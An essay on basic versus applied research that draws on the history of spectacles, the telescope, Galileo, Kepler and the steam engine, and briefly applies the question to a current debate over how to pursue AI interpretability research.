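# Practical Aims and Open-Ended Inquiry in Research: What the History of Technology Shows and What It Suggests for AI

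## Basic research, applied research and craft knowledge

Research can aim at practical problems that people want solved soon, or it can pursue questions about how the world works with no use in view. The history of technology supplies examples for both approaches. Reading glasses became common after 1300, made by craftsmen who had no adequate theory of lenses. As The American Scholar's *Galileo’s Spyglass* recounts, the spyglass grew out of their trade, and Galileo improved it and pointed it at the sky. Advocates of practical work can cite the lens grinders, who helped people read for three centuries, while advocates of open inquiry can cite Galileo, who discovered the moons of Jupiter without any practical demand for them. The two sides disagree about how much money and talent each kind of work deserves.

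### The terms

Craft knowledge is knowing how to make something work, learned by practice and trial, without an explanation of why it works. Spectacle makers in the 1400s used it to grind concave lenses for short-sighted customers. Applied research is aimed at a stated practical goal, such as the electric lighting that Thomas Edison's laboratory developed at Menlo Park. Basic research is done to understand something, whether or not the researcher has a use in mind. James Clerk Maxwell's theory of electricity and magnetism is a standard example.

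Basic research can be undirected or use-inspired. In undirected research, the researcher chooses the question instead of starting from a sponsor's problem. For example, as a medical student in Strasbourg in the 1870s, Paul Ehrlich tried dyes on tissue, and his professor let him continue. Use-inspired research seeks fundamental understanding needed to solve a practical problem. Louis Pasteur, for example, worked out what microbes do while dealing with spoiled wine, sick silkworms and rabies.

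Governments classify research in their statistics by a somewhat different scheme. The OECD's *Frascati Manual 2015* (2015) sets it out for the organisation's mostly rich member countries and many others. The manual defines basic research as work that seeks new knowledge of the foundations of phenomena "without any particular application or use in view". Applied research is original investigation "directed primarily towards a specific, practical aim or objective". A third category, experimental development, draws on research and practical experience to make or improve products and processes.

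Pasteur's work on rabies had a very specific use in view, so a statistician applying the manual might well classify it as applied research. The manual does have an intermediate category, "oriented basic research", for work that should yield a broad base of knowledge for recognised problems, such as research towards energy savings with no specific product in mind. To count as research and development at all, results cannot stay tacit, that is, remain only in the heads of the people who produced them. A lens grinder's skill, handed from master to apprentice, would not count, so a comparison of basic and applied research based on spending statistics leaves out much craft knowledge.

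### Motive, knowledge and choice

Much of the argument confuses why a researcher does the work, what kind of knowledge it produces, and who chose the question. "Curiosity-driven" describes the researcher's motive, "fundamental" describes the knowledge, and "free" describes the choice of question, but writers use the words interchangeably. The career of the chemist Irving Langmuir at General Electric illustrates the differences.

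The political scientist Donald Stokes writes in *Completing the Bush Model* that General Electric manufactured electronic components with surfaces no scientist had seen until they appeared in the technology. Langmuir became fascinated by these surfaces and worked out their physics. His work was a fundamental advance in physical chemistry, won him a Nobel prize, and laid the basis for patents that secured the company's market position for years. By this account his motive was largely curiosity, but he worked in a company laboratory, and the surfaces he studied existed only because the company made them. Someone hoping to repeat his success could conclude that funders should adopt any of three different policies: hiring curious people, paying for research on fundamental questions, or putting scientists next to a factory.

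General Electric was not an exception. The historian David Edgerton (2008) credits industrial firms, ahead of universities, with pioneering the scientific study of photography, metallurgy and the semiconductor. A funder can let researchers choose their own questions, but can't make them curious or guarantee that the answers will be fundamental.

### Flexner's case for useless knowledge

The modern argument for open-ended inquiry owes much to an essay in *Harper's* magazine by the educator Abraham Flexner. Flexner was defending the kind of institution he ran, since he wrote the essay in his last year as director of the Institute for Advanced Study, which was privately financed and sheltered Albert Einstein and Kurt Gödel (Der Standard, 2017).

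Flexner (1939), in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, describes asking George Eastman, the founder of Kodak, to name the most useful worker in science. Eastman chose Marconi, the radio inventor. Flexner replied that Marconi's share in radio was practically negligible. He credited Maxwell, whose calculations dated from 1865, and Heinrich Hertz, who detected electromagnetic waves in 1887 and 1888, and said that neither had cared about utility. He argued more generally that most of the great discoveries that benefited mankind were made by people who only wanted to satisfy their curiosity. His other examples were Michael Faraday's work on electricity, the non-Euclidean geometry that relativity later required, and Ehrlich's "fooling" with dyes, which led to the staining methods hospitals use to examine blood.

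Some of Flexner's examples support a different conclusion from the one he drew. In his rayon example, workmen at a French factory made a craft discovery on the production line when the water that hardened the fibre accidentally stopped flowing and they found that the spinning went better without it. In his example from probability theory, the mathematicians had a practical aim. He says they wanted to rationalise gambling and failed, but left behind the basis of insurance. Pasteur's work fits his argument least well. Flexner claims that the benefits of bacteriology could never have come if Pasteur and the others had been preoccupied with usefulness, yet shortly afterwards he describes Pasteur working on the problems of vineyards and breweries and developing far-reaching theory from them.

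He admitted that freeing researchers from the demand for usefulness would also free some "harmless cranks" and waste some money, but he thought the gains from bacteriology alone far outweighed the waste. He also thought the satisfaction of a free mind was enough to justify such research, even if it never proved useful. Later advocates have mostly kept the stories about radio and dropped this second argument, perhaps because it is harder to use in a request for funding.

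### Bush's report

In *Science The Endless Frontier* (Bush, 1945), a report to the president, Vannevar Bush, the engineer who directed American wartime research, proposed a new federal agency to pay for basic research, chiefly in universities. He worried about the balance between university research and research by industry and government. Between 1930 and 1940, annual research spending by industry and government rose from $140 million to $309 million, while spending by colleges and universities rose from $20 million to $31 million.

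Two sentences from the report became slogans. One states that basic research "is performed without thought of practical ends", and the other that it is "the pacemaker of technological progress". The report also argues, more carefully, that basic research builds up "scientific capital" on which applied work draws. It accepts that nobody can predict accurately what a particular investigation will yield, but holds that some fraction of many investigations is certain to prove important and useful. This claim is easier to defend than Flexner's because it can be true even if a great many projects lead nowhere. However, it doesn't specify how large the fraction is, or whether it is larger for applied projects.

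Bush's second argument was that basic research trains people, whatever becomes of their results. Many leaders of the radar effort, for example, had spent the years before the war exploring the atomic nucleus.

Bush also knew that the division was untidy. He wrote that much of the scientific work in government agencies was intermediate, because it had practical objectives and commonly involved long, fundamental investigation. Stokes gives a political explanation for why the sharp division prevailed anyway. Scientists wanted federal money to continue after the war and federal control to shrink. Bush's plan for a self-governing foundation with a very broad remit failed, and by the time Congress created the National Science Foundation (NSF) in 1950, other agencies had taken over nuclear, military and medical research. But the doctrine survived, because it suited an agency whose remaining job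 was to fund mostly pure science in universities, and because it implied that leaving scientists alone would bring practical benefits.

### The linear model, and whether anyone held it

In the linear model, innovation runs in one direction, from basic research to applied research to products. Critics often trace the model to Bush, and historians disagree about whether anybody believed it. Godin (2006), in *The Linear model of innovation*, treats it as a real framework and one of the first for relating science to the economy. Its precise source had never been documented, and people who used or attacked it mostly took it for granted. A first version came out of the US National Research Council's efforts to promote science to industry after the First World War. The MIT economist W. Rupert Maclaurin then broke innovation into successive steps in the 1940s and 1950s, and Godin credits him with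 proposing what was later called the linear model.

Edgerton takes the other side in a 2004 essay titled "'The linear model' did not exist". Part of his complaint, in *The hosepipe and other revolutionary icons*, is that no academic would want to be seen advocating the linear model and most scholars define themselves against it, yet popular histories of invention still assume it. *Linear model of innovation* expresses a milder doubt, granting that the idea was once influential but finding that nobody upheld it as strongly as its critics imply.

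The National Science Foundation (NSF) did put the linear model in writing, however. Works in Progress' *Innovation is not linear* quotes its second annual report, in which the NSF set out a sequence of basic research, applied research and development and said that each stage "depends upon the preceding". The NSF had an obvious interest in saying so, but this is a clear statement of the model from the body that awarded the grants.

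Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two claims. The strong claim is that each new technology begins with a discovery in basic science, and spectacles are enough to refute it. The weak claim is that applied work will eventually stall if nobody adds to basic knowledge. Bush mostly made the weak claim, warning that industrial development "would eventually stagnate", but he also wrote that new products rest on principles developed "in the purest realms of science", which sounds much like the strong one, so readers on both sides can find support in the text. *In defence of the linear model* (2010) complains that many criticisms depend on loose interpretations, which seems fair when a critic refutes the strong claim and then treats the weak one as refuted too. The OECD lists its categories in the traditional order but warns that the order implies no sequence, since development can inform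 basic research and basic research can lead straight to products.

### Stokes's table

Pasteur cared about understanding as much as any pure scientist and about use as much as any engineer. A single line with basic research at one end and applied research at the other would have to place him at both ends. In his 1997 book *Pasteur's Quadrant*, Stokes replaced the line with two separate questions: whether the work seeks fundamental understanding, and whether considerations of use inspire it.

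| | No use in view | Use in view |
|---|---|---|
| Seeks fundamental understanding | Pure basic research (Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom) | Use-inspired basic research (Pasteur) |
| Does not seek it | Not empty, but Stokes leaves it unnamed | Pure applied research (Edison) |

Edison's box comes with a cautionary tale. One night Edison heated a filament in a vacuum, observed the effect that physicists now call by his name, noted it down and went back to commercial lighting. Stokes borrows from the economic historian Nathan Rosenberg the thought that Edison, had he stopped to consider what the effect meant, might have shared a Nobel prize for discovering the electron. A firm practical aim can carry a researcher straight past something larger. (Whether Edison would have counted this as a loss is another matter.)

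Stokes concluded that understanding and technical skill sometimes advance independently and sometimes drive each other, and that use-inspired research often links them. His table improves on a single line from basic to applied research, but it sorts work only by motive, not by who chose the question or what came of it. It also has no clear place for a spectacle maker, who was hardly doing research.

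### The argument from history: three premises and a conclusion

With the terms apart, the usual case for funding open-ended research looks like this:

1. Craft and applied work reach useful goals without theory.
2. Open-ended inquiry produces the largest changes.
3. Nobody can predict those changes in advance.
4. So funders should reserve a share of their resources for inquiry with no stated use.

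The premise about craft is the easiest to establish because a few good cases are enough. Joel Mokyr's summary of Rosenberg's work, reproduced in Klein's *More on the Linear Model of Science and Technology* (2015), goes further. It describes technology as a field of knowledge in its own right, which gives science its instruments and much of its agenda, and adds that engineers have often done things that scientists had declared impossible.

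Showing that open-ended inquiry produces the largest changes takes much more evidence. We would have to count the failures as well as the successes of both open-ended and practical research, and judge what would have happened without the research. Flexner made that judgement about Marconi, whom he called "inevitable", but didn't ask whether Maxwell was inevitable too.

The premise that research results are unpredictable is probably true, but it supports open-ended inquiry less than its proponents suppose. Practical work also produces surprises. The spyglass was a tradesman's curiosity, and the rayon workmen were trying to make thread. For the premise to favour inquiry with no stated use, that inquiry must have more heavy-tailed returns, meaning that a few projects yield most of the total value and most yield little, and the rare successes must be large enough to cover the cost of the rest.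 Even then, the recommendation to set aside a share of funding for such inquiry doesn't specify the size of the share, so a funder could follow it by setting aside either 5 per cent or 60 per cent.

A current dispute in AI concerns that last gap. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a trained neural network and why it produces its outputs. Engineers can train networks to do remarkable things without being able to explain how the networks do them, which makes the engineers somewhat like the lens grinders. In December 2025, Nanda and colleagues (2025) announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that their team at Google DeepMind had given up on fully reverse-engineering networks. They now favour pragmatic interpretability, which means choosing problems for their expected effect on AI safety and checking progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable substitutes for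 a goal nobody can yet test directly. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), a researcher at OpenAI writing in a personal capacity, defended the ambitious approach, which seeks a full account of how a network works. The DeepMind team agrees that some of the field should follow pure curiosity, but expects that too many researchers already choose to.

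## Spectacles and the telescope

### Spectacles before there was a theory of them

On 23 February 1306 a Dominican friar, Giordano da Pisa, told a congregation in Florence that the art of making eyeglasses was less than twenty years old. Historians usually date the invention to about 1286 because of this remark, which appears in English in the University of Oxford's *Spectacles*. The remark is good evidence that spectacles were new, but of little else. It survives only because a listener wrote the sermons down. "Not yet twenty years" is a round number, and taken literally it makes 1286 the earliest possible date, not necessarily the most likely one. Giordano also said he had met the inventor, whom the sermon does not name.

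Baldanzi and Farini (2024), in *Firenze e la storia degli occhiali*, also cite a chronicle from a convent in Pisa, which says that the friar Alessandro della Spina copied spectacles from a first maker who wanted to keep the secret, then cheerfully taught the method to everyone. By April 1300, the Venetian authorities were forbidding glassworkers to pass off ordinary glass as crystal in goods including "discs for the eyes", so the trade was already profitable enough to attract fraud. In 1684 a Florentine historian filled the gap in the record by making up an inventor, Salvino degli Armati, and an epitaph for him. The hoax lasted until 1920, when a scholar pointed out, among other things, that the word "inventor" did not exist in the Italian of the early 1300s. The episode is a caution for anyone who argues from case histories, because it shows how strongly people want an invention to have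 an author and a home town.

We know more about how the first spectacle makers worked, because some of their lenses survive. The optical engineer Rolf Willach measured many of them for a volume by van Helden, Dupré and colleagues (2010), *The origins of the telescope*. He examined twelve lenses from northern Germany, most of them from riveted spectacles of the 1300s. The flat faces had grinding marks. The curved faces had none, but they had raised air bubbles that he could feel with a fingertip. He concluded that glassmakers had blown a sphere, cracked small discs out of it with a cold copper pipe, and ground only the backs flat. Discs from one sphere have the same curvature, so a maker could match a pair without knowing any optics.

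Willach also thinks the idea came from monks who polished discs of rock crystal and noticed that letters looked larger underneath. A reliquary in Halberstadt, made between 1220 and 1225, has windows of this kind, some of them slightly convex. His replica of one disc makes a page readable for an ageing eye. This shows that the monks could have made the discovery this way, but Willach overstates the evidence when he treats it as near confirmation that they did.

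By the 1460s Florence had something close to a prescription trade. In October 1462 the duke of Milan asked his ambassador there for three dozen pairs of spectacles, because Florentine ones had the best reputation in Italy. Some were to be for distance, which young people needed. Baldanzi and Farini identify this as the first documented mention of concave lenses for the short-sighted. In 1466 the next duke ordered convex lenses in five-year steps for ages 30 to 70, and concave ones in two strengths. Grading convex lenses by age works because the lens of the eye stiffens at much the same rate in nearly everybody. The stiffening causes presbyopia, which makes close work hard from middle age, so a shopkeeper who knows a customer's age can make a fair guess at the right lens.

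Baldanzi and Farini report 52 known spectacle makers in Florence between the early 1400s and the mid-1500s. They also report an estimate that the six working in 1525 made at least 42,000 pairs a year, in a city of 60,000 people. The estimate is rough because it is based on incomes and numbers of workmen, but even half that output would have meant that Florence exported spectacles.

Physicians had a theory of vision but were little help. Katrien Vanagt, in the volume by van Helden and colleagues, finds that most medical books of the 1500s left spectacles out of their treatments. Georg Bartisch, who wrote on eye diseases in 1583, offered advice on giving them up, though customers kept buying them. Hieronymus Mercurialis, who taught medicine at Padua, accepted that spectacles worked and tried to explain why. He believed that vision depends on spirits that stream out of the eye, and that in the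 long-sighted these are too thick. He reasoned that glass is full of tiny pores, which thin the spirits as they pass through.

### What optics could and could not say about lenses

Medieval scholars had a serious science of optics, but it mostly dealt with subjects other than lenses. Its main authority was Ibn al-Haytham, an eleventh-century Arab mathematician whom Latin readers called Alhacen. He knew that a ray entering a denser medium at a slant bends towards the perpendicular, and that light travelling in the opposite direction follows the same path. He used these basic rules of refraction chiefly to work out how the atmosphere shifts the apparent positions of the stars.

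The historian A. Mark Smith, also writing in the volume by van Helden and colleagues, finds only one proposition in Alhacen's treatise that follows light through a transparent sphere. It explains why a small object behind a glass ball looks like a ring. The diagram in the Latin manuscripts wrongly shows the rays staying apart behind the sphere, where they should cross. Alhacen's medieval followers came to believe that all the rays leaving one point meet again at one point on the far side. If that were true, a well-made lens would not blur, and its middle would work no better than its rim.

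Johannes Kepler put this right in 1604. He took a globe of water, imagined parallel rays falling on it, and traced them one at a time, using angles of refraction that went back to Ptolemy. The geometry is simple enough to repeat. If a ray strikes a globe of radius R at angle i and bends to angle r inside, it leaves on the far side and crosses the central axis at a distance from the centre of

R sin i / sin 2(i − r).

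Ptolemy gives a refracted angle of 22.5° for a ray striking at 30°, so the ray crosses the axis 0.93 of a radius behind the globe. A ray striking at 60° bends to 40.5° and crosses at 0.38 of a radius. One that just grazes the edge crosses almost at the surface. The further out a ray strikes, the sooner it crosses the axis, so there is no single focus, a defect now called spherical aberration. Kepler concluded that only a narrow shaft of light, hitting within about 10° of the axis, comes to a good focus, roughly one radius behind the globe.

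He also tried it by letting sunlight through a round flask of water and moving a sheet of paper away from the flask. Close to the flask, he saw a broad disc of light with a small bright dot in the middle. As he drew the paper back, the disc shrank and the dot brightened until the two merged. He noted that the spot where they merged was hot enough to set off gunpowder floating on cold water.

In the same book he treated the eye as an optical instrument that projects an upside-down image onto the retina, the layer at the back. This explained how spectacles work. In an ageing eye, light from a nearby page would focus behind the retina, and a convex lens makes the rays start converging before they enter the eye. In a short-sighted eye, light from far away focuses in front of the retina, and a concave lens spreads the light before it enters. The explanation came about three centuries after spectacles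 were invented, and it gave their makers no reason to grind lenses differently.

### Why the telescope took so long

A Florentine shop of 1462 could supply every part of a telescope. The kind that appeared in 1608 has a weak convex lens at the front and a strong concave lens at the eye. It magnifies by the ratio of their focal lengths (the distance at which a lens brings parallel rays together, or from which it makes them seem to spread). In van Helden and colleagues' volume, Albert van Helden works out an example from one of the first spyglasses to reach Naples, which was about 36 cm long. A spectacle maker would have had in stock a 48 cm lens for the front and a 12 cm lens for the eye, which would fit that length, since 48 − 12 = 36, and would magnify 48 / 12 = 4 times.

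Why did nobody combine the two kinds of lens for a century and a half? Van Helden rejects the popular story that the invention was a lucky accident. In that story, retold in the University of Oxford's *The telescope*, two children playing in the Middelburg shop of the spectacle maker Hans Lipperhey looked through two lenses at once and saw a distant weather vane appear much closer. He argues that if putting two such lenses in a tube were enough, it would be hard to believe that no one had done it earlier, when hundreds of spectacle makers handled both kinds every working day.

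Some people had evidently tried combining lenses earlier. The Neapolitan scholar Giambattista della Porta hinted in print in 1589 at what a convex and a concave lens could do together, and when he saw a spyglass in 1609, he dismissed it as a hoax taken from one of his own books. The early combinations enlarged the blur along with the picture. They made a distant ship look bigger but showed no more detail than the naked eye could see, so they had little practical use.

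Learned men knew that they needed two optical elements for a telescope. In Italy they hoped to use large concave mirrors, but nobody in the 1500s could make one accurately enough. A bump on a mirror changes the light's path by twice the bump's height, while the same bump on a lens changes it by only about half the height, so a mirror has to be about four times as accurate.

In England, William Bourne, a self-taught gunner and town official, wrote to the queen's treasurer around 1580 proposing a device that combined a convex lens with a concave mirror. He wanted the lens to be 30 to 40 cm across, when spectacle lenses measured about 3 cm. Sven Dupré, in the volume by van Helden and colleagues, traces this requirement to Bourne's careful observation that, as he backed away from a convex lens, the image grew until it filled the glass and then blurred. Bourne reasonably inferred that a wider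 lens would give a bigger image. But magnification depends on focal length, not width, so his partly correct theory led him away from the answer. He probably never built the device.

Meanwhile, lens-making had improved for reasons unconnected with telescopes. Older lenses were cut from blown glass spheres, which sag under their own weight, so the lenses curved more in one direction than in another. This fault, called astigmatism, blurs the image and made the lenses unsuitable for telescopes. Printing raised the demand for reading glasses, and in the late 1400s makers in Nuremberg began to grind discs of window glass in a hollow metal mould, which gave a much more even curve. The Venetians copied them within a few decades.

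To find out how good the new lenses were, Willach tested 57 of them, made between the early 1500s and the mid-1600s. He used each as the front lens of a telescope with a modern eyepiece and photographed an optician's chart six metres away. Five lenses were good, four were mediocre and 48 were extremely bad. Even with one of the best, which magnified 3.3 times, the bottom two lines of the chart were illegible. When he covered all but the central 1 cm of that lens with a cardboard ring, the whole chart was sharp. The ring did little for mediocre lenses.

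Covering the rim of a lens can make the image sharper. An image is sharp when every part of the lens sends the light from one point to the same place. These lenses bend light too strongly near the rim, partly because of the aberration that Kepler had described and partly because of uneven grinding. At the distance where the middle of the lens gives a sharp picture, light from the rim has already crossed over and lands as a haze. The rim also supplies most of the light, because the central 1 cm of a 3 cm lens is only a ninth of its area. Covering the rim removes most of the haze but dims the picture, which matters little in daylight. For a spherical surface, the width of the blur grows with the cube of the opening's diameter, so an opening a third as wide makes the blur about 1/27 as wide.

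Nobody wearing such a lens in spectacles would notice the fault, because the pupil uses only a patch a few millimetres wide at any moment. Makers therefore had no reason to improve the rim, since it gave customers nothing to complain about.

Willach believes that this ring, or diaphragm, was Lipperhey's real contribution. His strongest argument is how fast the telescope spread. Willach and van Helden write in *Long Route to the Invention of the Telescope* that no one had a telescope in the summer of 1608 and everyone had one a year later. Lipperhey applied to the Dutch States General for a patent on 2 October 1608. Within a fortnight a rival had presented a similar device, and the assembly refused the patent because it saw no way to keep the device secret. Rivals could not have copied a better way of grinding lenses that quickly, but they could have copied a cardboard ring after seeing it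 once. Telescopes that survive from the following decades have small diaphragms. Della Porta's sketch of August 1609 also seems to show an opening of about 1 cm, though van Helden warns against reading too much into it.

Willach's evidence is circumstantial, because he infers the diaphragm from old glass and later instruments rather than from a description by Lipperhey. His 57 lenses also survived by chance, so they are not a fair sample of what shops stocked in 1608. If he is right, though, steady improvement in lenses does not fully explain the telescope. He found no substantial progress in grinding during the 1500s, which would mean that lenses good enough for a telescope had existed for some eighty years before anyone covered their edges. Kepler had explained in 1604 why covering the edges helps, but in a Latin treatise that a Middelburg spectacle maker is unlikely to have read.

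### Galileo's reasons

Galileo, then a professor of mathematics at Padua, heard of the device through his friend Paolo Sarpi, a Venetian friar who had heard the news by November 1608 and doubted it. He built his first spyglass from spectacle lenses in the summer of 1609, and it magnified about three times. By the end of August he had built one that magnified about eight times and presented it to the Venetian Senate as an aid in navigation and warfare.

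Spectacle lenses could not take Galileo much further, so he had to grind his own. A shopping list from that winter includes artillery balls for shaping concave lenses, as well as mirror glass, polishing powder, pitch and felt. By his own account he made 60 or 100 front lenses, of which only a handful were good enough to show what he had found in the sky. He had a lens for a twentyfold telescope by November and an instrument fit for observing planets by early January 1610. A shopkeeper selling spectacles could hardly have afforded to throw away nine lenses in ten, and would not have earned more by doing so.

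It is hard to say how far curiosity drove Galileo. He sold a useful device to a naval power. He showed the Moon to his former pupil Cosimo II, the young Grand Duke of Tuscany, then named the moons of Jupiter after Cosimo's family, the Medici, and within months had a post at the Tuscan court. He also had a scientific interest that predated the telescope. In 1597 he had written to Kepler that he agreed with Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre and made the Earth a planet, but that he dared not publish because he had seen how many people ridiculed the idea. Van Helden points out that the subject then disappeared from Galileo's surviving letters and that his research was about motion. The telescope revived an opinion he had held for years but done little about.

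On 7 January 1610 Galileo saw three small stars in a line beside Jupiter. Over the next few nights they changed places but stayed with the planet, and on 13 January he counted four. He had missed one earlier because his telescope showed so little of the sky at a time. He had not expected to discover moons, but when he observed Venus later that year, he was checking a prediction.

Neither discovery proved that the Earth moves, but Jupiter's moons proved that some bodies circle a centre other than the Earth. They also refuted a common objection to Copernicus, that a moving Earth would leave its Moon behind. Jupiter moved according to every theory, yet it kept four moons.

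The phases of Venus were stronger evidence. In Ptolemy's system, Venus always stays between the Earth and the Sun, so its lit side faces mostly away from us and we would only ever see crescents. If it always stayed beyond the Sun, we would never see a crescent. Galileo saw it change from a small, nearly round disc to a half, and then begin to narrow into a large crescent. Venus therefore goes round the Sun, and Ptolemy's arrangement was wrong. But the Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe had proposed that the planets circle the Sun while the Sun circles a motionless Earth, and his system gives exactly the same phases. Direct evidence that the Earth moves came only in the late 1720s, when James Bradley explained a small yearly shift in the positions of stars as an effect of that motion.

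### When theory took the lead

Galileo's telescope magnified twenty times and showed a patch of sky between a third and two thirds as wide as the Moon. By van Helden's reckoning, there was little left to discover with it after about two years, and the way to improve it came from a book.

Kepler published *Dioptrice*, the first theory of the telescope, in 1611. He did not have the exact law of refraction, so for light entering glass at angles below 30°, he took the refracted angle as roughly two thirds of the incoming one. From this he proved that a lens with two equal convex faces focuses parallel light at a distance equal to the radius of its faces. (For glass with a refractive index of 1.5, the modern formula gives the same result, 1/f = (1.5 − 1) × 2/R = 1/R.) He could explain why the Dutch combination worked, but he had no rule for the exact distance between its lenses.

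He also showed that two convex lenses would give a distinct, enlarged image, upside down. A spectacle maker playing with lenses was unlikely to discover this, because two convex lenses give mostly a blur until the gap between them is close to the sum of their focal lengths, whereas a convex and a concave lens give some enlargement as soon as they are roughly in line. The advantage of two convex lenses is a wider view. Behind a concave eyepiece, the beams from different parts of the scene spread apart, and the pupil catches only some of them. A convex eyepiece brings them together at one spot, where the observer can put an eye.

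People were slow to build Kepler's design, which used two convex lenses. Its inverted image was useless at sea, and Kepler may not have been recommending it. Antoni Malet, in the volume by van Helden and colleagues, notes that Kepler gave the design a single proposition, outside his discussion of telescopes, and suspects that he never thought of it as a working instrument. The Jesuit astronomer Christoph Scheiner used two convex lenses around 1615 to project the Sun's image, and in 1630 reported that looking through them gave a brighter image and a much larger field. The design spread in the 1640s. In 1655 Christiaan Huygens found Saturn's largest moon with a telescope that magnified 50 times and still took in the whole width of the Moon.

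Makers did eventually read Kepler. Carlo Manzini, a count from Bologna who ground his own lenses, thought in 1660 that experience alone might be enough to build a Dutch telescope. But when he moved on to designs with three, four or five lenses, he relied on Kepler's *Dioptrice* to predict which would be shorter and which would magnify less, then adjusted them by trial and error.

Theory could also slow the work. A simple lens bends blue light more than red, so bright objects seen through it have coloured fringes. Isaac Newton came to believe that every transparent material spreads colours in the same proportion to how much it bends light. If so, a second lens that cancelled the fringes would also cancel the magnification. He therefore gave up on lenses and built a telescope with a mirror.

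Newton was wrong to think that glass always spreads colours in the same proportion to how much it bends light. For the same bending, flint glass, which contains lead, spreads the colours considerably more than ordinary crown glass. With typical modern values, a concave flint lens six tenths as strong as its convex crown partner removes the main colour error and leaves four tenths of the crown lens's focusing power. Chester Moor Hall, an English lawyer, had such lenses made around 1730 but published nothing. He is supposed to have got the idea from the human eye, which he wrongly took to be free of colour error. John Dollond, a London silk weaver turned optician, at first defended Newton. Then a Swedish mathematician, Samuel Klingenstierna, showed that Newton's rule could not hold in general. Dollond went back to the experiments, found the rule false and patented a colour-free lens in 1758.

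Theory eventually contributed to spectacles as well. In the 1820s the astronomer George Biddell Airy noticed that he was not using his left eye for reading. He looked at a point of light through a pinhole and moved it nearer and further away. At six inches the point stretched into a line, and at three and a half inches into another line at right angles to the first. His eye was astigmatic, meaning that it focused light more strongly in one direction than in the other. From the two distances he calculated a lens with one spherical and one cylindrical face, and an optician ground it for him. Airy had used calculation to design a kind of spectacles that makers had not found by trial and error in the more than five hundred years since Giordano's sermon.

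### What a pair of reading glasses is worth

Spectacles are easy to undervalue beside the telescope, which changed astronomy. Two randomised trials give an idea of how much spectacles help people who work with their hands.

In the PROSPER trial, reported in 2018, researchers in Assam recruited 751 tea pickers aged 40 or over who had presbyopia and no glasses. They gave half of them free reading glasses, which cost about $10 a pair, and gave the other half theirs at the end of the trial. The average amount of tea picked by the group with glasses rose from about 25 kg a day to 35 kg. The group without them also improved, from 26 kg to about 31 kg, probably because of the season. The difference between the two gains was a little over 5 kg a day, or roughly 22 per cent.

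The THRIVE trial, reported in 2024, measured how free glasses affected income. It covered 824 people aged 35 to 65 in 56 Bangladeshi villages, many of whom had jobs that need close vision, such as weaving and tailoring. Both groups started with a median income of about $35 a month. Eight months later, the median was about $47 in the group given glasses and still $35 in the other.

Participants in both trials knew whether they had glasses, which may have affected how hard they worked. The Bangladeshi incomes were also self-reported, while the daily weight of tea is harder to exaggerate. Neither trial shows what spectacles did for a Florentine bookkeeper or tailor in 1466. Still, reading glasses are plain convex lenses in a few graded strengths, much like the spectacles the duke of Milan ordered by age, and a gain of a fifth in output for $10 is large.

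The telescope's practical benefits and the discoveries made with it, such as the moons of Jupiter, can't be measured on a common scale, but the optical case rules out any fixed order among craft, curiosity and theory. Craft led for the first three centuries and supplied the telescope's parts. Curiosity, mixed with a good deal of ambition, drove people to make better lenses than spectacle wearers needed. Theory led only once there was an instrument to explain. This is also only one case, and a famous success. Bourne's letter happens to survive, but most of the people who spent years on mirror designs that failed left no record.

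## Steam engines, telegraph cables, radio and scurvy compared

People can find other cases to support a different lesson from the telescope's. Those who think practice leads theory tend to cite the steam engine, while those who think theory leads practice tend to cite radio. In the work on the first Atlantic telegraph cable, a mathematical physicist clashed with a confident experimenter. The Royal Navy had a cure for scurvy that worked for decades, then failed after the navy switched to a different fruit. We can compare the four cases by what people knew at the start, who set the problem, what theory added and how long the work took.

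### The steam engine

As English miners dug deeper in the 1600s, water came in faster than their pumps could remove it. In 1698 Thomas Savery, a gentleman inventor, patented a steam pump to solve this problem. It condensed steam in a closed vessel to suck water up, then let in high-pressure steam to drive the water higher. Metalworkers could not yet make vessels strong enough to hold that pressure, so the pump never drained a mine. Thomas Newcomen, who sold ironware in Dartmouth, spent ten years developing a different machine and had one running near Birmingham in 1712.

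In Newcomen's engine, air pressure rather than steam did nearly all the pushing. Steam filled a cylinder beneath a piston at about atmospheric pressure. A jet of cold water condensed the steam, leaving a partial vacuum, and the air above forced the piston down. The piston pulled down one end of a large beam, and the other end lifted the pump rod. Ferguson, in *The Origins of the Steam Engine*, gives the first cylinder a diameter of 21 inches, a stroke of just over six feet and a vacuum of about half an atmosphere. The piston's area was therefore about 0.22 square metres, and the air pressed on it with roughly the weight of 1.1 tonnes. At 14 strokes a minute, the engine's power was nearly 5 kilowatts, or a little over six horsepower.

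The design depends on two ideas that most scholars in 1600 rejected: that air has weight and that a space can be empty. In 1643 Evangelista Torricelli upended a tube of mercury in a dish, saw the column drop and leave a gap at the top, and argued that the air outside was holding the rest up. Otto von Guericke, the mayor of Magdeburg, pumped the air out of two joined metal hemispheres and showed that teams of horses could not pull them apart. Christiaan Huygens sketched a cylinder in which exploding gunpowder would drive out the air. His former assistant Denis Papin replaced the gunpowder with steam and published the design in 1690.

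Cohen (2009), in *The Rise of Modern Science as a Fundamental Pre-Condition*, argues that Newcomen could not have built his engine without this physics, since the idea of a vacuum contradicted common sense everywhere. Ferguson also calls the sequence of ideas from Galileo to Papin indispensable. They are probably right, but no record shows where Newcomen got his ideas, and Ferguson only thinks we ought to assume that he knew Papin's published work. The Swedish engineer Marten Triewald, a contemporary of Newcomen, thanked God for giving mankind the engine through "ignorant folk" without a university certificate.

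The science of the vacuum also owed something to practical men. Galileo reported in 1638 that a suction pump cannot raise water more than about ten metres, which he had learned from a workman called in to repair a pump. Torricelli studied the same limit with mercury, which was convenient because it is nearly 14 times as dense as water, so the column is that much shorter.

Newcomen added a great deal to Papin's design. Papin meant to cool the cylinder by throwing cold water on the outside, which would have allowed three or four strokes a minute. Newcomen sprayed the water inside and got 12 to 14. Triewald says Newcomen discovered this by accident, when water leaked into the cylinder of a trial engine and the piston came down so hard that it smashed the bottom. Even if the story is true, Newcomen had to work out from the wreckage what had happened. He also made the valves open and close automatically.

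The physics of air therefore came before the steam engine, but the physics of heat came mostly after it. People who say that science owes more to the steam engine than the engine owes to science are usually thinking of heat. John Smeaton improved Newcomen's engine by methodically varying its proportions and measuring the results. *James Watt, Instrument Maker* (2021) reports that an engine Smeaton built in 1775 produced 72 horsepower, compared with 60 for the engines it replaced combined, and burned roughly 60 per cent as much coal.

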